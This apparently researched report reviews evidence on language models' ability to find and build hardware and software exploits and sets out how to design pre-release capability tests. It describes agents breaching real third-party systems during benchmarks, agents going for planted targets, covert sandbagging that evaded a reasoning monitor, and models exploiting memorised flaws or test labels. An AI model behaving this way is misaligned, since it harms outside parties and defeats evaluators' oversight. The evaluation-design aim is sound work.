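Pass@5 = (number of questions with *cᵢ* of at least 1) / *N*

Pass@1, the share of all attempts that were right, was 81.3 per cent (65 of 80) on the C910 and 83.0 per cent (83 of 100) on the simulated processor. Pass@5, the share of questions that the agents got right at least once in five tries, was 93.8 per cent (15 of 16) on the C910 and 100 per cent (20 of 20) on the simulated processor.

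If each attempt on the C910 had an independent 81.3 per cent chance of success, Pass@5 would be about 99.98 per cent. The actual Pass@5 was lower because the agents got one question wrong all five times.

Pass@5 also makes the agents look more useful than they would be to someone without the answers. If five attempts produce different conclusions, that person doesn't know which to believe. Retrying is more useful when writing an exploit, because the attacker may be able to tell when the code works.

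The results also depended heavily on elicitation, which is the use of tools, time and instructions to bring out a model's full ability. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 17.5 per cent on the C910 when a single agent did all the work. Dividing the work among five agents raised the score to 68.8 per cent, and adding a program that checked whether the measurements supported the conclusion raised it to 81.3 per cent. The full system is more expensive to run because it processed nearly four times as much text as the single agent. But a company that tested only the single agent would have measured about a fifth of the success rate the same model could reach.

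For one question, the agents had to find out whether the simulated processor was fetching data before programs asked for it. They planned two measurements, but their program made only one, which seemed to suggest that it was. Without the extra check, they repeated that measurement in three further versions of the program and gave the wrong answer. With the check, the system detected that the second measurement was missing and sent the agents back to make it, and they correctly concluded that there was no sign of early fetching.

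Building an exploit takes much more than knowing such a property. For example, some Spectre attacks require a processor's predictions to carry over from one program to another. An attacker who learns that a processor behaves this way still needs a victim program with suitable code, a way to make it access a secret, a way to read the result and a way around any defences. ProcReverser supplies none of these. Other researchers had already demonstrated Spectre attacks on the C910, so the system didn't reveal a new weakness in that chip. Lyu and colleagues present its reports as a guide to what researchers should test next.

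The C910's design is public, so the model may have seen some of the answers in training. The simulated processor is a better test because the team could change its settings without telling the agents. In one case, the agents correctly found that a small internal store had 8 entries in one version and 16 in another. On a third processor, the SiFive P550, the agents reached at least partial conclusions on 23 of the 26 questions, but the team didn't score those conclusions for correctness.

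All three processors use RISC-V, an open instruction set that is rare in ordinary PCs and servers. The study didn't test Intel, AMD or ARM processors, or any other language model. It also didn't cover how a processor spreads data across its memory chips, which a Rowhammer attacker needs to know.

### Finding new leaks outside the processor

uGen reproduces known attacks, so it can't show whether a model would find a new leak. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, looked for new ones on iPhones. Their system, SCAgent, searches for side channels, which are indirect signals that reveal private information. An iPhone app with no special permissions can read some general statistics about the phone, for instance, and these change depending on what the user is doing.

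SCAgent uses Gemini 3 Pro to suggest signals that might reveal a user's activity, and to check each one against the system's documentation and the limits on ordinary apps. It then takes a few measurements to see whether the signal is informative. This produced 39 signals, across 24 system interfaces, that earlier studies hadn't reported. Using the most promising signals, SCAgent identified which of 100 apps a user had opened with 98.1 per cent accuracy and which of 100 websites the user had visited with 96.7 per cent accuracy. The best earlier method scored 94.1 and 93.7 per cent. Without the signals known from earlier work, SCAgent's accuracy was still 95.0 per cent for apps and 90.1 per cent for websites.

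Those percentages don't measure the language model alone, because a different kind of machine-learning model made the final identifications. They also don't apply to Spectre. Xu and colleagues deliberately leave out attacks that measure the processor's internal state directly, and say that extending the system to them would require new ways of measuring and checking. By the definition used here, SCAgent doesn't produce hardware-level exploits.

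It is still useful evidence about discovery. The researchers told the model what kind of leak to look for and what an ordinary app can do, but didn't give it the list of signals it eventually found. As with μRL, the search found new examples of a known kind of leak, not a new kind of attack. The team reported the weaknesses to Apple in January 2026, and a later experiment on iOS 26.4.2 still identified websites with 96.5 per cent accuracy.

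Research on physical side-channel attacks, which exploit signals such as a device's power use, provides less evidence. A survey, *LLM agents security duality* (2026), describes AgentSCA, a 2023 system, as the first to apply a language-model agent to these attacks. The agent read descriptions of the hardware, wrote measurement scripts and improved them using statistical feedback. The survey says that agents reduce the expertise and cost such attacks require, but its account of AgentSCA doesn't show by how much, because it includes no success rate or comparison with people working without the system.

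### Tests on Rowhammer itself

At least one study, led by Microsoft and presented at a workshop on memory security in June 2026, has tested agents directly on Rowhammer. In *AI Agents Can Defeat Security by Obscurity for Rowhammer Defenses*, Saroiu, Wolman and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find sequences of memory accesses that would get past or overload seven defences. The agents sometimes knew a defence's full design, sometimes part of it and sometimes none of it.

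The agents' three goals were to cause bit flips, to make the memory carry out as many protective refreshes as possible, and to hold up the memory controller for as long as possible. The last two can slow a computer down without changing any data. Saroiu and colleagues report that the agents achieved these goals however much information they lacked, and conclude that secrecy shouldn't count as a layer of defence.

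Earlier memory defences took longer to break because their designs were secret. If agents can find the gaps in a defence without knowing its design, attackers may break future defences sooner.

However, the study describes all seven defences as "underprovisioned", meaning they lacked the resources to stop every attack. The agents were looking for existing gaps, so their success doesn't show that they could beat a defence with enough capacity. The abstract doesn't name the models, give success rates or mention an attack on a physical computer. A sequence that flips bits is also only part of an exploit.

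There appears to be no published test in which a language model wrote a Rowhammer exploit that gained access to a real machine. This doesn't show that current models would fail. The Spectre results can't substitute for such a test, because uGen's agents could learn from every failed attempt and the average run took less than eight minutes. Rowhammer feedback can be much slower and less informative. On a module that produces no bit flips, like most of the DDR5 modules in the ZenHammer experiments, an agent couldn't tell from the flip count whether its code was improving.

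## Compare with results on software and firmware exploits

No published study has tested whether language models can write a complete Rowhammer exploit, so the nearest evidence comes from software. Researchers tested models on many software exploits in 2026, and the best models did well. Software and hardware exploits require some of the same skills, so these results are useful evidence about only certain parts of writing a hardware exploit.

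Someone exploiting a software bug usually starts with very little, such as the ability to overwrite a few bytes they shouldn't be able to touch. They have to work out how the program arranges its memory, try something, find out why it crashed and try again. One bug is rarely enough on a modern system, so they often have to combine several. An attacker who has already caused a useful Rowhammer flip is in much the same position, because they have to turn a small change to memory into control of the machine. A model that can do this with software bugs can probably do it with a bit flip too, although causing the flip is a different problem.

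### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) tests agents on 898 known vulnerabilities in real software. 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 are in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 are in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. For each one, the agent gets the source code, a description of the vulnerability and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to write an exploit that runs code with rights it shouldn't have.

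The testers hide a secret value where only such code can read it, and the agent has to submit that value. A second agent then reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the exploit used the assigned vulnerability. Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026 and released only to selected organisations, obtained the secret 226 times, 157 times through the assigned vulnerability and 69 times another way. A real attacker wouldn't care which vulnerability worked, so 226 is arguably the better measure of danger, although a model may remember some well-known vulnerabilities in old software from its training.

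The table counts only exploits of the assigned vulnerability. For the last column, the team turned on standard defences, such as randomising where code sits in memory, and had each model retry the tasks it had solved.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) | Total with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
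| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview solved 17 per cent of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 13 per cent. The highest achievable score may be below 100 per cent, because an unknown number of the vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit. Across all the runs, including some that lasted six hours, the agents solved 239 different tasks. The defences stopped most of the exploits, though part of the drop could be due to chance, since each model got one attempt at each task.

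How long a model kept working also affected its score. Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6 and often stopped early after concluding that a vulnerability wasn't exploitable. It spent an average of 14 minutes on a task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. In the six-hour runs, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits well after two hours. A short time limit therefore understates Mythos Preview's ability more than Opus 4.6's.

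The companies turned off their safety filters for these tests, but GPT-5.4 still refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23. These refusals count as failures. When the team turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task.

Academic researchers designed the benchmark, but Anthropic helped run the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 trials, and only a Claude-based judge assessed those trials. Wang and colleagues also say that Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions, but Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in Anthropic's own account, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, that all models had identical prompts. Differences in how the testers ran the models may therefore explain part of the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but the gap between those two and most of the other models is too large to explain this way.

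The kernel tasks are the closest to hardware work, and only Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved more than one of them. Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to conditions much like those of Rowhammer. Other programs keep changing the memory, some attacks depend on timing the attacker can't fully control, an exploit for one version may fail on another, and a crash gives little information about the cause. GPT-5.5 solved 22 of these tasks, and solved eight of them again with the defences on, so an agent can sometimes cope with such conditions.

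However, the team could package every task so that other researchers can run it under the same conditions, which nobody can do with a memory module's electrical behaviour.

### What Mythos Preview did for Anthropic

ExploitGym's agents start with a known flaw. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic staff also asked the model to find the flaws itself. With no human help after the initial request, it found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let anyone on the internet take full control of certain servers.

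Mythos Preview's largest improvement over the previous model, Opus 4.6, was in writing exploits. Opus 4.6 found vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits.

Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model to find a way to take over a program remotely, left it running overnight and had a complete exploit in the morning. This is the most direct evidence that the model could help a novice, but it is an anecdote rather than a measured success rate, and the engineers worked at the company that built the model.

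Mythos Preview found many Linux kernel bugs that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it hadn't managed to exploit any of them, because the kernel has several layers of defence. The Linux exploits that worked all started from an ordinary account on the machine. In nearly a dozen cases, it combined two to four bugs to get root access.

One published example is especially relevant to Rowhammer because it uses a bug that lets a program change individual bits of the kernel's memory. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview this Linux bug, which had been patched more than a year earlier, and the model turned it into an exploit that obtains root access. The work took half a day and cost under $1,000.

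That is close to the last step of a Rowhammer attack, turning a fault into access. But the software version is easier because the bug is the same in every copy of the affected code, while a Rowhammer attacker has to work with whichever bits can be flipped in a particular memory module. The exploit also needed a permission that most well-protected machines don't give ordinary users.

Outsiders could check only part of this in April. More than 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details and published digital fingerprints of some of its reports. Once a report comes out, anyone can use its fingerprint to confirm that Anthropic had it in April, but not that an exploit works.

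Cheng and colleagues later provided better evidence with ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd that uses 41 old V8 vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview managed to run its own code in 21 of them. No other model did so in the standard setup. Anthropic ran the Claude trials itself, but Cheng and colleagues received the transcripts and verified the results. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model and called it "a step up over previous frontier models", according to OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

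InfoQ (2026) reports that the Linux kernel's security team went from receiving two or three bug reports a week to receiving between five and ten a day, and that most are now correct. This supports the claim that models can find bugs, but it doesn't measure how well they can exploit them.

### Could smaller models have done the same?

AISLE, a security company, tested freely available models on bugs that Anthropic had publicised and found that the models could have detected them too. If so, restricting access to Mythos Preview hinders attackers less than Anthropic suggests. But Fortune (2026) points out that AISLE gave the models only the pieces of code it already knew contained the bugs, while Mythos Preview had searched whole programs.

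Experts told Fortune that an attacker could get around this by splitting a program into pieces and having a small model check each one. That might work, but most of the pieces wouldn't be faulty, and someone would have to investigate every false alarm the model raised. A test that includes only faulty code can't measure how many there would be.

ExploitGym allows a fairer comparison of how well models write exploits, because every model starts with the vulnerability and an input that triggers it. Even with that help, GLM-5.1 exploited only four vulnerabilities, while Mythos Preview exploited 157. The objection is therefore fairly strong for finding bugs but much weaker for exploiting them. For Rowhammer, the comparison on exploitation matters more, because the effect is already known.

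Small models are still worth testing. GLM-5.3-Flash's success rate in the ProcReverser study rose almost fivefold when researchers organised the work better, and a similar effort might also raise a small model's exploit score.

### Five attack chains in October

In April, Mythos Preview couldn't break into a Linux machine over a network. Less than seven months later, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described an unreleased research model that could do so if the server was using a particular networking feature. The attack gave root access without a login or any user action.

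It was one of five attacks in the post. Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) describes how well public records match Anthropic's account.

| Target | What the attack achieved | What outsiders could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Opening a web page started another program on a Mac | Google's release notes credit Anthropic researchers and Claude for some of the fixes |
| Safari | A web page could read the user's history, cookies and data from other sites | Apple's notes credit Anthropic researchers and Claude for the main fix |
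| Android | Someone with a stolen, locked phone could extract photos and other data | The Hacker News couldn't find the fix in public records |
| Windows | An attacker could repeatedly crash a server, but not steal data | The public vulnerability entry exists, but names a different component from Anthropic's account |
| Linux | An attacker could obtain root over a network | The main version of the kernel has a fix, but not every Linux distribution had adopted it |

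Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* reports Anthropic's statement that Google had patched 62 Chrome vulnerabilities from the project, 13 of which let an attacker escape the sandbox that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer.

The vendors' credits are good evidence that many of the bugs were real and that Claude helped find them. The credits don't show that the model combined the bugs into working attacks, or how much of the work people did. TuttoTech's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that the company neither named the model nor described every stage of the work. Nobody outside the company can repeat the tests without access to the model, and Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* says the report documents no independent replication.

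If Anthropic's account is accurate, two details make the results more relevant to hardware. According to TecnoAndroid's *Claude concatena exploit reali*, the model had no source code for Windows and worked from the compiled program. Device makers often keep their firmware's source code secret, which now looks like weaker protection. The Android attack also involved tests on a real Pixel 9 phone, not just on virtual machines. However, the flaws were in software and should behave the same way on any phone running the same version.

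### The exploit on Apple's M5

In May 2026, the security company Calif announced an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of a Mac with Apple's M5 chip. The exploit relied on flaws in macOS, although headlines such as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Helps Crack Apple M5 Security Within A Week* (2026) could give the impression that the processor was faulty. *Calif MIE, Part I*, which describes a later attempt to repeat the attack with another model, traces the flaws to code that Macs use to connect to file servers.

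The M5 is relevant because it has a defence that should stop attackers from using such flaws. 9to5Mac's *Calif team details how Anthropic Mythos helped build a working macOS exploit* (2026) explains that the defence, Memory Integrity Enforcement, relies on memory tagging. The hardware labels pieces of memory and checks the labels when a program uses them, so a program that accesses the wrong piece should fail. Calif's exploit worked with this defence active. According to Calif's post, as quoted in *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit*, it used two vulnerabilities and only normal system calls, the requests any program can make to the operating system.

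Mythos Preview helped find the bugs and helped throughout the exploit's development. Daring Fireball's *Aided by Mythos Preview, Researchers Announce MacOS Kernel Exploit* (2026) quotes Calif as saying that its researcher Bruce Dang found the bugs on 25 April. The team had a working exploit by 1 May.

The model found the bugs quickly because they belonged to known classes, but ETV Bharat reports that getting past the new defence still took considerable human expertise. The same could happen with hardware, where an attacker may understand Rowhammer and still get stuck on a defence that nobody has described. A model that handles the familiar parts quickly would help an expert team a lot, but a novice would still lack the expertise to do the rest. Nobody knows how long Calif's team would have taken without the model, so the six days don't measure uplift.

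### Caliptra and other firmware

Among hardware-level exploits, the software results apply most directly to those against firmware. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found firmware vulnerabilities that let them take full control of smartphones, but they didn't name the phones.

A clearer case came in December. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust, a small part of a chip that checks that firmware is genuine before the chip runs it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that an Anthropic agent reviewed Caliptra's code and found a flaw in how it handles firmware updates. The flaw could have let the chip run firmware that had not passed the check. Caliptra's developers had fixed the flaw by the time Anthropic published its results.

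The flaw could be serious because so much else depends on the root of trust, but an attacker might need a lot of access to exploit it. NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* describes a Caliptra flaw that lets an attacker who already has some access to the machine bypass the same kind of check. OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) rates that flaw as medium, at 5.7 out of 10. It may be the one Anthropic found, but the match is unconfirmed.

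Anthropic also tested how well its models find this type of mistake, where a program runs normally but breaks a rule it should follow. The benchmark had 21 old examples from four software projects. An agent using Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of them from the source code alone, and 20 when the researchers told it which rule applied. Working out the rule is therefore a large part of the difficulty. That step should be easier for a root of trust, whose main rule is never to run unverified firmware.

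Newer models did much better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. But some of that improvement may come from memory, since recent models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing the code. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, the three models found none, one and five.

Firmware also gives an example of a model adapting a known method to an undocumented device. TechRadar's *Could this be the end of BIOS-locked laptops?* describes a Reddit user who said that Claude had helped them unlock 55 hidden settings on an HP laptop. The user ran the project, needed physical access and special equipment, and warned that the result might not work even on similar HP models. Claude could help because the undocumented details were in firmware that the user could copy from the laptop and analyse.

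### Where the comparison breaks down

Nobody can copy the missing information for Rowhammer out of a device in the same way, because it lies in the memory's electrical behaviour, not in code.

Chip designs exist as code, and tools can search them for mistakes. Caspia Technologies (2026), which sells such a tool, claims in a press release that its analysis of Caliptra's hardware design found 10 critical problems and more than 50 high-priority ones. A model that could read a processor's full design might find logical mistakes, and perhaps leaks like Spectre, but most large chipmakers keep their designs secret. Even a complete design wouldn't show how strongly two cells in a finished memory module affect each other.

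Software mistakes are also much easier to confirm. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because a standard tool can separate real ones from false alarms almost perfectly. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview's successful runs averaged 55 minutes and 226 model calls, so the agent could test an idea and change its approach many times in one run.

Testing a Rowhammer program can take far longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each run takes three hours and a correct program flips a bit in only 5 per cent of runs. After twenty runs without a flip, the agent couldn't reject the program, because a correct one would produce no flips 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). Getting that figure below 5 per cent would take 59 runs, or more than a week, after which the agent would have to change something and start again.

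Carlini and colleagues argue that models weaken any defence that works mainly by making attacks tedious, because a model can get through tedious steps quickly. The argument applies to some hardware defences, including secret ones, and the Microsoft-led study of Rowhammer agents reached a similar conclusion. But a three-hour memory test still takes three hours however fast the model is, and an attacker would need many machines to run many tests at once.

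A June 2026 trade article distinguished more sharply between software and hardware, saying that Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, had produced no Spectre-class findings. Its author works for a chip-design vendor, which may benefit if customers think general-purpose models are poor at checking chips. Still, Anthropic's later disclosures fit the claim. The October attacks used software flaws, and the flaws reported in December were in Caliptra's firmware, macOS, the Linux kernel and the Rust compiler.

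But this is weak evidence that the models can't find such leaks, because there is little sign that anyone asked them to. In the April work, Anthropic's agents mostly searched a program's source code for mistakes, and the team chose the kind of mistake it knew best and could check most easily. Agents given that task would probably have reported no new Spectre-class leaks even if they could find one.

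## Design a pre-release test of exploit capability

To find out whether a model can write a hardware-level exploit, a company has to ask it to write one and give it hardware to test the code on. No AI company appears to have published such a test for Rowhammer or Spectre. Anyone designing one can still learn a lot from tests of software exploits, whose designers have already run into most of the likely problems.

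### What current tests cover

Knowledge questions are the easiest tests to run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results on WMDP, a multiple-choice set about dangerous capabilities. In capture-the-flag (CTF) security competitions, the model breaks into a small, purpose-built system to find a hidden piece of text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. The advanced ones cover reverse engineering, memory flaws, cryptography and disguised malware, according to The Decoder.

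Other tests use real software. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 projects. ExploitGym and ExploitBench are harder because the agent has to use a vulnerability to gain access. In a cyber range, a simulated company network, the agent has to combine many steps into a whole attack.

| Type of test | The model's task | Example | What a good score leaves open |
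|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Choose the right answer | WMDP | Whether the model can write code that works |
| Security competitions | Find hidden text in a purpose-built system | AISI's 95 tasks | Whether it can attack a system that isn't a puzzle |
| Reproducing known flaws | Trigger a bug that somebody else found | CyberGym | Whether it can gain anything from the bug |
| Exploit development | Turn a bug into access | ExploitGym, ExploitBench | Whether it can cause a fault in hardware |
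| Simulated networks | Get from a foothold to control of the network | AISI's ranges | Whether it can do so while defenders respond |

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

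OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes four public and two internal cyber benchmarks, and Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 names five, plus AISI's cyber ranges. All of them test software skills, and none involves Rowhammer, cache timing or Spectre. One of the benchmarks in OpenAI's card, SRE-Bench, includes firmware, but the agent has to work out how the program behaves rather than break into a device.

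Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes the closest thing to a test suite for hardware exploits. Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, has AI agents attack physical phones and routers. Astra solved 86 of the suite's 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven hardest. The published examples are attacks on the devices' software. Irregular plans to add embedded systems and peripherals, which would make the suite cover more firmware.

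Google's coverage is harder to judge. The blogger Zvi complained in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro, an older model, described tests without giving their results, though this is one reader's opinion.

### Choose an attacker and a target

"Hardware exploitation" is too vague to test, so the tester needs to define a specific task. For each FrontierCyber challenge, Irregular specifies the system to attack, the outcome that counts as success, and the agent's starting position. In a Rowhammer test, the agent could start with an ordinary user account on a particular machine with its normal settings, and succeed by gaining root access. The tester should also decide what kind of attacker to consider, since a novice with one laptop needs different help from a specialist with many memory modules.

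Testers can easily build something different from what they planned. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the number of completed runs as 11 and 12.

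But a mistake in a router's settings let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* adds that AISI's review had missed the mistake. The result is still impressive because the models had no passwords, but it applies to an attacker already inside the network. Evaluators can catch such a mistake by checking the records of the runs for stages that the agent skipped.

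A missing defence can be just as misleading. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI turned off Credential Guard, which uses the processor to isolate Windows login secrets, because it didn't work well with the range's virtual machines. Leaving out a defence would be a worse problem in a test of hardware attacks, because the chips' own defences are part of the target.

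OpenAI had a similar problem with a browser. Astra broke into it after 29 hours, but experts found that the build lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to the official release. The mistake didn't change the conclusion in this case, but OpenAI only knew that because somebody checked the build and reran the test.

A model can also fail at a step that doesn't involve the skill being tested. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested didn't finish Cooling Tower, which is meant to test attacks on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the result was almost no evidence of how well it could attack such equipment. Similarly, an agent's failure to log in to a test machine isn't evidence that it is bad at Rowhammer.

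### Use chips and programs the model hasn't seen

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects that the model's memory of old vulnerabilities inflated the score. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the intended vulnerability, so it exploited a different one that it recalled from its training.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the replacement, a set of 20 serious vulnerabilities in the same software that became public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. Memorization may have raised the original score, but it doesn't explain the model's ability. The warning signs of memorization are a very high score for very little work, a solution that doesn't use the assigned flaw, and a drop on newer tasks.

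New tasks can give away answers too. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target and was not told how many there were. Some early versions of the model inferred that there was only one from a label in the test's software that included the phrase "single_true".

A hardware test can use a published effect such as Rowhammer, because a real attacker can also read about it. But the chip, the victim program or the defence should be new to the model. A tester could ask a chip maker for samples before they go on sale, or change the settings of a simulated processor, as in ProcReverser. SRE-Bench uses 19 private programs written for the benchmark.

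OpenAI already has one non-security test on unfamiliar hardware. In KernelGen 1P, an agent writes fast low-level code for OpenAI's own chips and uses performance measurements to improve it. Astra does well, which suggests that strong models can adapt code to a new chip when feedback is quick and clear, but Rowhammer feedback is often slow or unclear.

### Check what happened on the machine

An agent's claim of success is weak evidence, as the uGen experiments showed. Wang and colleagues generate a new secret for each ExploitGym run, so the agent can't guess or remember it. FrontierCyber uses hidden values in the same way.

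Even then, the tester has to establish how the agent got the secret. OpenAI found that the public grading program for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding bugs in browser code, couldn't reliably identify which flaw an agent had triggered. OpenAI added a second agent that reads the record and checks whether fixing the intended flaw stops the attack.

Agents may also attack the test itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running ExploitGym compromised another company's systems. OpenAI later built a simulated version with tempting targets around the hardest tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went for those targets in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. A tester who checked only whether the agent had the secret could mistake theft from the test's own infrastructure for skill at writing exploits.

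For Rowhammer, two control runs would help:

- A specialist runs an exploit that is known to work on the same type of machine. If it fails, the machine may be unsuitable, and the agent's failure means very little.
- The tester runs the agent's successful exploit on an otherwise identical machine whose memory doesn't produce bit flips. If the exploit still works, it probably used a software bug.

Intermediate results matter as well. ExploitBench has 16 checkpoints, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own. If *cᵢ* is the number of different checkpoints the model reaches on vulnerability *i* over five attempts, and running its own code counts as all 16, then:

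score = (*c₁* + *c₂* + … + *c₄₁*) / (16 × 41)

A Rowhammer test could have checkpoints for learning the memory layout, causing any bit flip, repeating that flip, flipping a useful bit, and gaining access. A model that got from the first checkpoint to the fourth would have done most of the difficult work but would still score zero on a test that counts only access.

The score combines the best results from all five attempts, so it measures what a persistent attacker might achieve but gives little idea of how reliable the model is. Testers should also report the success rate for single attempts.

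### Allow enough time, tools and money

OpenAI acknowledges in its card that its results are a lower bound, because better prompts, tools or training might bring out more ability. How far the results fall below the model's actual ability depends largely on the budget.

AISI usually limits each of its shorter tasks to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) so that it can compare old and new models. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time within that limit, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the usual limit.

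Time limits have the same effect. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest time, just over five hours. The median was 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours and $429, so a test that ended after a day would have missed at least half of its successes. A score still rising when the budget runs out is the clearest sign that the budget is too small.

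The ProcReverser study showed that how the work is organised also matters. OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 assistant agents at once in its expert-supervised tests.

For hardware attacks, the tester needs to budget for enough identical machines as well as tokens, because an agent that has to share one machine may appear less capable than it is.

Internet access is a harder choice, because attackers have it but agents can misuse it. AISI gave agents internet access to match a real attacker's tools, and in a few runs the agents took action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI then paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and redesigned its evaluations. AISI ran Zero Energy offline, and a hardware test can run offline too, with local copies of the research papers, the public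 Rowhammer tools and the uGen notes. Without these copies, the test would measure an attacker with less information than a real one could find online.

### Switch refusals off to measure ability

A model that refuses a task scores the same as one that can't do it. Astra scored 63 per cent on a 60-question biology test when OpenAI counted refusals and partial refusals as failures, and 90 per cent when it counted them as successes. Its ability lies somewhere between the two, so if the danger threshold were 80 per cent, evaluators couldn't tell whether Astra had reached it.

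The test should preferably use a version of the model that its developer trained to refuse as little as possible, because switching off the filters around a model doesn't always stop it from refusing. GPT-5.4 still refused some ExploitGym tasks with its filters off. The tester should still read the failed attempts, because a model may refuse by writing an outline instead of code. Tests of the public version, with its safeguards on, measure what users can get from the model rather than its full capability.

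A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, its accuracy on WMDP fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly.

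This shows that Astra can hide its ability when instructed to. It doesn't show that Astra does so unprompted. But OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had (quoted in Zvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

A tester could pair an exploit task with a harmless task that needs the same skill. For example, an agent could measure a processor's cache to make a program run faster, then make the same measurement as part of an attack. If it does well on the first task and badly on the second, the tester should suspect a refusal or sandbagging before concluding that the model lacks the skill.

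### Run the test more than ten times

Ten runs tell a tester less than most people would expect. Suppose an agent fails all ten. If its true chance of success is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of ten failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. A two-sided 95 per cent interval leaves 2.5 per cent at each end, so the upper limit is the value of *p* for which:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.31

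The result therefore doesn't rule out an agent that succeeds almost a third of the time. The table gives exact intervals for this and other results.

| Successes | 95 per cent interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| 12 of 12 | 74–100% |
| 0 of 36 | 0–10% |
| 0 of 72 | 0–5% |

Mythos Preview's improvement on The Last Ones, from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10, could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 37 per cent of the time. The later version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts on Zero Energy are strong evidence that its success rate there is high, but not that it is perfect.

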